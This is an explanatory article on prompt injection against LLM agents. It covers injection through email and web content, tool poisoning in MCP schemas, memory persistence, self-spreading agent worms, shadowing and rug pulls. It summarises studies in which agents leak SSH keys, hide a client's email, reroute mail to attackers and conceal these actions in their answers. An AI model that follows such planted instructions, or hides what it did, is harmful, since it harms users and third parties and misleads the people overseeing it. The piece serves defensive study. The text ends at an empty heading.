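# Prompt injection through tool schemas and agent pipelines: attack classes and red-teaming practice

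## What is prompt injection, and why can text that an agent reads redirect it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. The result can be as mild as a translation service printing a joke instead of a translation, or as serious as an assistant with access to someone's mailbox forwarding the contents to a stranger. In September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that ranks software weaknesses, put prompt injection at the top of its first list for language-model applications in August 2023. It kept that position in the November 2024 edition, according to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026).

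An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is complete. An agent that goes astray can do more harm than a chatbot that produces bad text, because the agent may send a message, change a file or spend money. Agents also read a lot of text that nobody has vetted, including web pages, emails, shared documents and even the descriptions of their own tools. Following a run in which nothing goes wrong makes it easier to see how a sentence in an email can redirect an agent.

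### A harmless run, step by step

A user asks an assistant which of today's emails are urgent. Before the model responds, the framework (the software library that connects the model to its tools and runs the loop) assembles a text. The text starts with the developer's instructions, usually called the system prompt, such as "be concise" or "answer in the user's language". The tool schemas, which are structured definitions of the available tools, follow, and the user's question comes last. This text is the context window, the single sequence from which the model works at a given moment.

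The model can only produce text, so to check the mailbox it writes a short request in an agreed format, naming the mail tool and specifying unread messages received since this morning. The framework recognises the format and runs the tool, which returns five messages with senders, subjects and full bodies. The framework appends them to the context window and runs the model again.

On this second pass, the model's input contains the standing instructions, the tool schemas, the question, its own earlier tool call, and emails from five different people. One email is from a landlord about a leak, and another is from a client who has moved a deadline to four o'clock. The model writes an answer that mentions these two. The loop ends there because the answer contains no further tool call.

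A longer task repeats the middle steps, perhaps dozens of times. Between passes the model retains only what is in its context window, which keeps filling with tool output. Late in a long run, the user's request may be one line among many pages of text, most of them written by strangers.

### What a tool schema contains, and how it reaches the model

The model in this run knew that a mail tool existed only because it had read a schema. A simple one might look like this:

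```json
{
  "name": "search_mail",
  "title": "Search mail",
  "description": "Find messages in the user's mailbox. Use this when the user asks about email.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "since": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Earliest date to include"
      },
      "unread_only": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "description": "Leave out messages the user has opened"
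      }
    },
    "required": ["since"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool when the model calls it, and the title is for people to read. The input schema lists the parameters and their types. Software can check a call against it, so a call that gives a number for the date will fail. The descriptions, one for the tool and usually one for each parameter, are ordinary prose that software can't check in this way. Their only use is to influence which tool the model chooses and what values it gives the parameters.

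Many agents receive their schemas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers put monthly downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The MCP overview describes three participants, the host, the client and the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host is the application the user sees, such as a coding assistant or a desktop chat program. It creates a client for each connection to a server, which is a program that offers tools and may run on the user's own machine or on a company's computers elsewhere.

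The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and input schema. The host combines the lists from all connected servers into one registry for the model, although a host with very many tools can load them as needed. When the model produces a tool call, the host routes it to the right server, which runs the tool and returns a result. The host then passes the result to the model as part of the conversation. A server can also change its tools later and notify clients that have requested such notices, which then fetch the list again.

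Servers can add text to the context window with few restrictions. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, note that the protocol sets no limit on the length or content of a tool's description, and that frameworks copy the description into the window word for word. They found the same for tool results. A mail tool from one publisher and a weather tool from another therefore add text to the same window, and a dishonest publisher can put an attack in the description itself, a variant of prompt injection called tool poisoning.

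Most of the safeguards are recommendations to whoever builds the host. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* (2026) section describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and advises clients to validate what a tool returns before passing it to the model. A separate overview in the specification goes further and requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before any tool runs. But it adds that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, so whether an assistant asks before it sends an email depends on its developers.

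### One context window

By the second pass of the mail run, the context window contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, the schemas and the emails. These do not deserve equal trust. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the ranking that developers intend, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages and the model treats tool output as information rather than as instructions. The software around the model expresses this ranking by wrapping each stretch of text in role tags, which are special markers for "system", "user", "tool" and so on.

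These tags are normally accurate, because the provider's software inserts them and the sender of an email can't choose which tag will surround it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token from the whole sequence, including the role tags. It was trained on many examples in which a good continuation carries out what the user text requests and only draws on what the tool text contains, so it tends to continue in the same way. But nothing inside the model checks which text led to a tool call before the call is output. When an operating system marks a region of memory as data, by contrast, the processor will not run that region as a program, whatever it contains. Role tags are only a convention that the model has learned, and the wording of the text between them can outweigh it.

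Ye and colleagues measured how far role tags determine a model's internal representation of who is speaking. They wrapped passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in each of four models, deliberately putting text that users had written under the tag for tool output. The classifier gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. So these models represented text that sounded like a user much as they represented text from a user, even when it was tagged as tool output.

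Attacks also succeeded more often when this internal confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the classifier scored the injected request as least user-like, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored the request as most user-like. The four models in the classifier experiments had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

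However, the same study also found that models do resist injections, often very reliably. When the researchers hid an unsophisticated injection in a web page, most of the models they tested followed it in 0 to 2% of attempts, though one small model did so in 26%. Why models resist is disputed. A model could resist because it recognizes that the text came from a tool and gives it no authority, in which case novel wording should make no difference. Or it could resist because the text resembles attacks it saw in training, in which case an unfamiliar attack has a better chance. Ye and colleagues conclude that the second explanation is mostly right. Their measurements support that conclusion for the models they examined, and it would explain why a model can pass a test made of known attacks and then fail against an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

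### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a problem that looks very similar. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A careless program builds a command by joining fixed SQL to whatever a visitor typed into a form, such as a user name. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs part of the input as code, although the program's author meant it to be data. This changes what the command does and may let the visitor read or delete the entire database.

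Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term by analogy with SQL injection. Developers were building products on GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, by appending a visitor's text to a prewritten prompt. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection because the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data as separate inputs too. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already did, and that injections in the data input still worked against it. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the post saying that the idea looked extremely difficult and perhaps impossible on the current architecture of language models.

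In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, worries that security staff who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix. He argues that a database distinguishes between commands, which the engine carries out, and data, which it stores or looks up. A parameterised query prevents the engine from ever treating a visitor's text as a command, however the visitor phrases it. A language model has no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can mark some text as data, or train the model to give instructions priority over it, but in his view these measures try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks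 it. He therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

Willison and David C agree on the mechanism but differ over what the database analogy is good for. It accurately describes how the attack gets in but is misleading about the remedy, as the two inputs of that OpenAI model show. Separate inputs help a database because the engine keeps them apart during processing, but a language model computes its answer from both inputs together.

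### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, to what security engineers call a confused deputy. This is a program that has legitimate powers and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. In the textbook case, the deputy was a compiler on a shared computer. It had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output, and one user named the billing records, which were in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

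An agent with a mailbox is in the same position as that compiler. It holds the user's permission to read and perhaps to send email. Suppose one of the five emails in the harmless run had contained a request to forward other messages, and the model had followed it. The model would have produced a well-formed tool call, the framework would have run it, and the mail system would have accepted it because it came with the user's credentials. No password would have leaked, no program would have crashed, and from the outside the call would have looked like one the user wanted.

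The fix in the textbook case is to let the compiler act on a file name only with the authority of the person who supplied it. That requires knowing where each request came from. In a language model, every output token depends on the whole context window, and a tool call carries no record of whose words produced it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and advises developers to plan for the confusion. He says a successful injection can do, at worst, whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that measure, an assistant that can only search mail is a much smaller risk than one that can also send it.

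### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Researchers came to these distinctions in stages, and the earliest cases did not involve agents. Preamble, an AI security company, reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, by its own account in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits that first report to Jon Cefalu. The public learned of the weakness only in September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which a line of input made GPT-3 abandon a translation task. Willison named the attack in a post a day later, and Preamble made its own report public on 22 September. By then a recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers were making it say other things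 for fun.

In a 2022 paper, Perez and Ribeiro sorted the attacks by aim, and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) summarises their two classes. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the developer's task with another. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's standing instructions, which a company may regard as a trade secret. An attacker can pursue either aim in more than one way. The early cases used direct prompt injection, in which the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instruction. Such attacks mostly harm the developer, and the attacker generally sees only their own session.

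In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (February 2023) described how someone other than the user could attack a language model. Search engines and office programs had begun to feed retrieved pages and documents to language models, so an attacker could put instructions in that material and wait for someone else's assistant to retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own GPT-4 test applications. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page influenced the chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. Greshake and colleagues argued that having a model process outside material resembles running a stranger's program.

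Indirect prompt injection harms a user who made an innocent request, and the attacker needs no account on the target system or contact with it. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in his CV instructing the model to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing unusual and sees nothing on the page that would alert him.

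Many writers use a third term, jailbreaking, interchangeably with prompt injection, a habit Willison (2024) objected to. In his definitions, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking means subverting the safety filters built into a model, for instance to obtain dangerous information. Prompt injection means attacking an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text in one prompt, and he does not count an attack as prompt injection without that mixing. According to the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a jailbreak disguises a harmful request as harmless, whereas an injection disguises ordinary input as an instruction from the system.

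Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that both OWASP and MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This is partly reasonable, since both attacks use crafted text, but Willison's distinction between them is more useful for agents. Forwarding an email is an acceptable request, so a model that never gives out dangerous information has no reason to refuse it. The act is harmful because the wrong person asked for it, which a filter that looks only for harmful content cannot detect. Willison has also observed that confusing the terms leaves applications exposed, because developers who take prompt injection to mean embarrassing chatbot replies conclude that it is the model vendor's problem.

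### When an injection does harm

An injected instruction can only do what the agent is able to do, so the same email may be harmless to one assistant and very harmful to another. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes the danger of data theft to a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could have influenced), and a way to communicate with the outside world.

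A mailbox alone provides the first two capabilities, since it holds private correspondence and anyone who knows the address can add to it. The assistant in the harmless run had only a search tool. A tool for sending replies would have given it all three. The third capability is easy to overlook because it may not look like sending. A tool that fetches a web address can pass on stolen information inside the address, and so can an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks. Willison thinks MCP adds to the problem because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A user might connect one server for private files and another for browsing the web, each reasonable alone, and create the dangerous combination without anyone having designed it.

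The third condition should include the ability to act as well as the ability to send data out, because theft is not the only possible outcome. An agent that can delete files, approve a payment or alter a program's source code can do serious damage without sending any data out, and in such cases access to private data matters less than the power to act. An attacker can even exploit an assistant that only answers questions. Greshake and colleagues list wrong summaries, suppressed sources and undisclosed advertising among the possible results of an injection, and a user who asked for a summary to avoid reading the document would find it hard to notice any of them.

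## How do instructions arrive through the results a tool returns, and how far can they travel?

### The mailbox run with one hostile message

A user again asks an assistant which of today's emails are urgent. This time the assistant also has a tool that marks messages as read, and one of the five messages is an attack disguised as marketing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario much like this one from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition in attacking agents.

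The run starts as before, with a call to the mail tool that brings the five messages into the context window. They include the landlord's email about the leak, the client's email about the four o'clock deadline, and a shop's newsletter. The newsletter contains an instruction from the attacker to mark the client's message as read and leave it out of the summary.

On its second pass, the model follows that instruction and writes a tool call containing the identifier of the client's message. The framework runs the call, the mail system accepts it as the user's own, and a one-line confirmation is added to the context window. On the third pass, the model answers that the landlord needs a reply about the leak today and that nothing else is urgent, and the loop ends.

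The answer is short, sensible and partly true, but it misinforms the user by leaving out the client. Marking the message as read also removes the bold type that might have caught their eye in the inbox later, so they don't find out about the deadline until the client calls.

A monitor would have little to flag in this run, since sorting mail often involves marking some of it as read. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's task. In one of their coding examples, an agent asked to fix a bug adds a backdoor to the program. A safeguard that looks for actions unrelated to the request, such as a mail assistant making a bank transfer, would miss both attacks.

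The competition gave attackers a lot of help. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A stranger writing to a real mailbox would first have to learn that the client's email existed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

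### Where the text sits

The newsletter reached the model because a mail tool returns whatever people send. Other tools have the same weakness, but they differ in what an attacker needs in order to write something the agent will read.

Some channels accept messages from anyone, including email, calendar invitations, support tickets and product reviews. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers attacked Google's Gemini-powered assistants through such channels, in one case using only the subject line of an email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 prompt injection incidents and demonstrations, reports that the same project used calendar invitations to operate connected devices and set up covert surveillance through Zoom.

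To use a web page, an attacker must own it or find a part of it that outsiders can fill. In the Arena's scenarios for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, the organisers put the hostile text in places such as sidebars and advertisements. The page's owner may be honest in such cases. Code repositories offer similar openings because many projects accept public contributions. In the coding scenarios, the organisers put the text in comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. Coding agents read all of these as they work, and they can usually run commands too.

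An assistant that draws on thousands of files can't fit them all in its context window, so many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software stores the documents in a database, finds the few closest in meaning to the current request and adds them to the model's input. An attacker therefore has to get a document into the collection, and the search has to select it. The user may never have opened that document and may not know that the assistant retrieved it.

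Images can also carry instructions. For *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built web pages in which a seller's picture contained a request to remember the seller's product and rank it first in future. They showed the pages to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Haiku 5.5. In a later session, the agent favoured that product in 40% of cases, although it had the lowest score of the candidates. The figure was 42.5% when the same request appeared as ordinary text and 2.5% when the picture was clean. A filter that scans only text would have missed the request in the picture. The test covered only one agent, running one model on artificial pages.

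### What the attacker is after

The aims behind these attacks fall into three broad groups: exfiltration, unauthorised action and distorted answers.

In one demonstration from *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a hostile email caused the assistant to open a web address that included the subject of another email the user had received. The request sent that subject line to whoever runs the website. The assistant's design affects how much more can leak. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an email assistant that uses RAG, and a hostile sender whose message influences both what the assistant retrieves and what it writes. Private correspondence unrelated to the user's request can then enter the context window, and the model can copy from it.

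In an unauthorised action, the attacker gets the agent to use its tools for something other than sending out data. Marking the client's email as read is a mild example, and the backdoor is a serious one.

An attacker who wants a distorted answer doesn't need the agent to call any tool. They can add false documents to a RAG system's collection so that it repeats the documents' claims. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) lists this among the uses of hostile documents. Limiting the agent's permissions offers little protection here, because the attack uses only the agent's ability to answer. The mailbox attack combined a distorted answer with an unauthorised action, and many realistic attacks would fit more than one group.

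An attack can harm people other than the user. Wang and colleagues sorted their test cases by victim, and the victims included owners of shared projects and people outside the organisation. For example, if an agent puts the wrong name on a payment record, the person harmed may be a supplier who has never used an AI agent.

### Whether the user can tell

Most people read little beyond an agent's final answer, so an attacker who controls that answer can hide an action that the agent has recorded openly elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues included such concealment in their definition of a successful attack. In most of their scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then graded the final answer on criteria that always included concealment.

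Many attacks that passed the check on the action failed the check on the answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, its answer also passed about 53% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out such actions far less often, and its answer passed in about 24% of those cases. The other answers failed at least one criterion, so an attentive user might have noticed something wrong. Concealment is therefore a separate obstacle for the attacker, and a test that counts only harmful actions does not measure it.

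Agents usually log their tool calls, and the mailbox run would have left an accurate entry. With only two entries in the log, a suspicious user could spot the one that didn't belong. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can do this with the long, complicated logs that real tasks produce, or with the model's written reasoning when the provider shows it. The log is still useful to someone investigating afterwards, if they have a reason to look.

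### Into memory and back

The attacks described so far end with the session, because the framework discards the context window. But many agents now keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or a team's conventions, and some read configuration files every time they start. If injected text gets into these notes or files, it can affect tasks in later sessions.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an expense report. The record names Northstar Travel as the company to be reimbursed. In an early session, the agent reads an imported note with an instruction to use Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and saves the instruction as a default rule. Someone then removes the note. Later the user requests a routine summary in a new session, and the agent completes it correctly except that it names Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

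Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, divide a prompt injection attack that persists across sessions into four stages. Hostile text enters the system (injection), the agent stores something derived from it (persistence), a later session loads the stored material (incorporation), and this changes what the agent does (activation). They built 486 test cases about shopping, travel and finance, and ran them in a sandbox with five models. After the first session of each test, they deleted the conversation history, kept only the stored files and data, and gave the agent an innocent request in a new session.

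On average, the agents stored the hostile material in 77% of attempts. A later session loaded it in 86% of those cases, and once loaded, it changed the agent's behaviour 65% of the time. Each model's overall success rate is the product of its three rates, and the average across all models and subjects was 41.9%.

Models with similar overall rates failed at different points. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 stored the material only 37% of the time but then nearly always acted on it. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, stored it 96% of the time but acted on only about 40% of what it later loaded. Agents that didn't store the material had usually refused explicitly. Those that stored it but didn't load it later had usually never searched their memory, so they avoided the attack more by luck than by resisting it.

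Text in files that the agent loads at the start of every session came back every time, compared with about half the time for text in a memory that the agent has to search. Injected text is therefore more dangerous in a configuration file than in a searchable archive.

Success also depended on what was planted. False facts changed the agent's behaviour in 74% of attempts, while unwanted actions succeeded in 36% and planted preferences in only 7%. Xie and colleagues' explanation, which sounds reasonable, is that an agent can simply accept a new fact, but a new preference competes with the criteria it already uses to choose. This resistance to planted preferences may not hold for other agents, though. The picture on the seller's web page also planted a preference, and it worked in 40% of cases in a study that used different models and tasks.

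Both studies made the attacker's first step easier. Xie and colleagues began every test with a hostile request addressed directly to the agent, so their results show what can happen after an agent accepts an attacker's request, but are weaker evidence of how readily it would store something from a web page. Wang and colleagues used outside content in most cases, but their main experiment also told the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which encouraged it to save a rule. If the agent didn't save the rule, they allowed one follow-up.

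That experiment tested Claude Code and OpenClaw (an open-source agent that people run on their own machines) with two models each. Once a rule from outside content was in memory, the agents followed it in 59 to 76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. These percentages exclude cases where the agent never saved the rule. The image test is better evidence on this point because it used a single exposure and counted every case.

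Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the later session looked normal. In 55.7% of the cases where the rule had reached memory, the agent adopted the attacker's choice and finished the legitimate task without signs of trouble such as looping or contradicting itself. An instruction to hide the change would have added little, since the user had no particular reason to be suspicious of one detail in otherwise ordinary work.

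Planted rules fade over later sessions. Wang and colleagues ran four unrelated sessions between the exposure and the test, using Claude Code with two models. In cases where the rule had initially been in memory, the rate at which the agent followed it fell from 70% to 60% with one model and from 62.5% to 50% with the other. In a few cases the agent ignored the rule at first and followed it later, so one clean session does not prove that the rule is gone.

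### From one agent to another

Agents also read what other agents write in shared chat channels, documents and code. In AgentHopper, a demonstration included in the survey *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an attack spread between coding assistants through hostile text stored in the repositories they worked on.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread more systematically in *AgentWorm*. They ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network, connected only by a simulated chat channel. OpenClaw suits this test because it loads its configuration files into the system prompt at every start without checking who changed them. The researchers scripted the first infection, then let the agents act on their own. They counted a trial as a success only if hostile text entered the next agent's configuration, took effect after a restart and then appeared in that agent's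 messages to others.

By this definition, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Part of this success came from repetition, since an infected agent could try each target up to three times. On the first attempt alone, the five models' rates were between 22% and 62%. In a separate test, all 90 infected agents still had the text in their configuration after five restarts, and none had corrected itself.

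Zhang and colleagues also tested chains of infection up to five steps long. Chains were shortest, at three steps on average, when each model had to write out the text itself. The models paraphrased as they went, and an instruction that had sounded authoritative came to read like a suggestion. Some agents refused to carry out the harmful command but still passed the text on, so a refusal did not always protect the next agent.

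The experiment assumed OpenClaw's default settings, which let the agent change its own configuration and run tools without asking for approval. Turning on the framework's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. The high success rates therefore depend on how the agent is set up as well as on the model.

### Messages that copy themselves

Injected instructions can spread between agents without changing any agent's configuration. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (*Here Comes The AI Worm*, 2024) showed that a single email could travel between assistants that only draft messages and look up old ones. They named the attack Morris-II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

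The attack relies on RAG. An assistant automatically stores each incoming email in its database. When the user later writes to someone else, the assistant retrieves old emails that seem relevant, and the hostile one may be among them. The hostile email contains instructions to collect private details from the other retrieved emails and to reproduce the whole text in the new message. The recipient's assistant stores that message, and the cycle can repeat.

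Cohen and colleagues built their own email assistant to avoid releasing a worm on a real service. They filled it with 100 emails from each of 20 Enron employees, taken from an archive that researchers often use. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, the attack succeeded in about one in five of the replies and expanded drafts, meaning that the assistant retrieved the hostile email and included both private data and a copy of that email in what it wrote. The attack succeeded less often when the assistant wrote a new email from just a subject line, because it retrieved the hostile email less often.

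They then simulated chains of 20 people, this time assuming that every assistant retrieved the message. Up to the eleventh step, more than 90% of attempts both leaked data and copied the text exactly. The rate then fell to between 40 and 80% by the end of the chain, depending on how many other emails the assistant had retrieved. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version published at a computer security conference, reports that each infected assistant infected 20 new ones within one to three days. That figure also comes from a test environment, and in practice it would depend on how much mail people exchange.

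The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the recipient's software must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically, and that the study does not describe a worm found on public email systems. The assistant wrote the text of each email but did not choose the recipient, so the private data went to the victims' own correspondents and not to the attacker. A leak of this kind could badly embarrass someone, but it would be of little use to a thief.

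A user who read the draft before sending it could also have stopped the chain. They would probably have deleted it, because the copied text and the list of private details were both visible. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that even if an attacker disguised the instructions, the stolen details would still be in view. An assistant that sends mail on its own removes this check. The models were from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the route depends on automatic storage and retrieval, which are ordinary features of such assistants.

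### Losing track of where an instruction came from

An investigator could still work out what happened in the mailbox run, because the context window contains only a few pages of text, including the newsletter. Each additional pipeline stage makes this harder.

Storage often changes the wording of what an agent reads because, as Xie and colleagues note, the agent may summarise or index it. Searching old emails for the saved sentence might therefore find nothing. The original may also have disappeared by then, as the note about Harbor Clearing had. The later session starts without the conversation in which the agent read the original, and has only a line in the agent's own notes that looks much like the lines the user asked for.

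Storage can also change how much authority the text has. A web page enters the context window tagged as tool output. If an agent such as OpenClaw copies an instruction from that page into its configuration file, the instruction returns in the next session as part of the system prompt, where it has the highest rank. A model that respected role tags perfectly would still follow it, because the tag is based only on where the framework found the text, not on how it got there.

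When a second agent is involved, the evidence is also split between machines. The receiving agent sees a message from a known colleague's assistant. The web page or email that started the chain appears only in the colleague's logs, which the recipient may have no right to read and the colleague has no reason to check. To trace a longer chain, someone would have to search the logs at every step, perhaps across several companies.

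Even researchers who control the whole environment can fail to trace how an injected instruction affects a later session. In the test with pictures on web pages, Wang and colleagues transferred only the agent's memory to the new session and checked that memory for the planted rule. In six cases they didn't find the rule, yet the agent still made the attacker's choice. Some of these could be coincidence, since the agent occasionally made the same choice after seeing a clean picture. Wang and colleagues suggest that otherwise, either their check missed a trace of the rule or the influence reached the new session by some other route.

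## How can a tool's own description or schema carry instructions?

The newsletter, the web page and the colleague's message all reached the agent while it was working on a task, but a tool's schema reaches it before the user's first request, along with any instruction its publisher has put in it.

### Present before the first request

Suppose the mail assistant also has a weather tool from another publisher. The user asks only about urgent email, so the model has no reason to call the weather tool, but it has still read that tool's description. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a poisoned tool can therefore change an agent's behaviour without running. A log of the session would show a call to the mail tool, which the user trusts, and no call to the weather tool.

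A tool's description may also have more authority than text in an email. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* that MCP clients commonly put tool names and descriptions into the system prompt. This gives them the system prompt's high priority, so a model that had learned to distrust all tool output might still follow a tool's description. A poisoned description also returns at the start of every session until someone disconnects the server.

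### What the user sees

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* named tool poisoning on 1 April 2025. In it, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer stressed that malicious instructions in a tool's description are visible to the model but not to the user. Invariant Labs sold security software for agents, which the post recommends, but other researchers have since reproduced the attack.

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to an MCP server offering a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the agent to read private files. When the user asked for a sum, the agent opened a file that can hold passwords for its other MCP servers, and then the user's SSH keys, which give access to remote computers. It sent the contents to the malicious server in an extra parameter of the addition tool. Cursor asked the user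 to approve the call, but the dialog showed a simplified version of the input in which the stolen key was not visible.

Other applications also hid tool details from users. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and found that all except Cline collapsed tool call details by default. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven applications in November 2025. Some displayed full descriptions on a settings page during installation but not when the tool ran. The approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline included every parameter, but the user had to scroll sideways to read a long value. Five of the seven applications ran no automatic check on the descriptions they received. Huang and colleagues also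 expect people who approve many calls a day to stop reading the dialogs, which would limit how much a better display could help.

### The main classes

The addition tool's instruction was in the tool's description, which is the simplest form of the attack and the one researchers have tested most. An attacker can put the instruction in a parameter's description instead.

A parameter can also do harm without containing any instruction, if it requires information the tool doesn't need. A weather tool might have a required field for the user's full name, and a model calling the tool will tend to fill it in. Zhang and colleagues found that this attack succeeded 76.5% of the time on average across ten models, the highest rate of the twelve attack types they tried. Instructions planted in descriptions succeeded 20.2% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the example parameter they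 print collects only the language model's name, which few agents have reason to keep secret.

In a rug pull, the user approves a harmless tool and its definition later changes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) permits such changes, though a draft of its specification forbids a server from offering different sets of tools on different connections. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), clients have no built-in way to notice that a definition has changed since the user approved it. The server sends the protocol's change notices, so a malicious server can omit them.

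Someone other than the original publisher may change a tool's description. In mid-2025, Li and Gao searched four registries, which are public directories of MCP servers, for entries that a stranger could take over. They found 212 whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts, so anyone could register the account names, and another 304 with a similar weakness because their owners had changed account names. Whoever took over such an entry could supply new descriptions under a name that users already trusted.

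A malicious change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the entire official public registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. 40.6% had at least one change that left every identifier the same, and 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine. The registry does not record tool definitions, so it cannot be used to measure how often those changed.

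Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for openly worded tool poisoning and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scanner could extract tool definitions from only about a third of the code repositories and would have missed disguised instructions.

In shadowing, a malicious server's tool description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. In their second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that offered only an addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about how to send email. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The wrong address appeared only in the arguments of the call to the trusted email tool. Invariant Labs notes that an attacker could combine shadowing with a rug pull so that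 the malicious server never appears in the log the user sees.

Li and Gao repeated the shadowing test with three models, making five attempts for each pairing of model and application. The attack worked in most settings in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call and sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway.

The last main class of attack exploits reused tool names. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an early survey of the protocol's risks, describes an attacker who registers a tool under the same name as a legitimate email tool. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends that names be unique within a server, but two servers can still use the same name. *ETDI* (2025) adds that if the attacker also copies the description and schema, the user and the model are unlikely to be able to tell the tools apart.

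An application can run the wrong tool even when the model chooses the right one. Li and Gao found that when two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always ran the one listed first, whichever the model had selected. Training the model would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the application. When the names are only similar, the model's choice still determines which tool runs, and the attack seems to be less effective. Zhang and colleagues combined a similar name with a false error message, and the attack's average success rate was 14.6%, the lowest in their study.

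### The first large measurement

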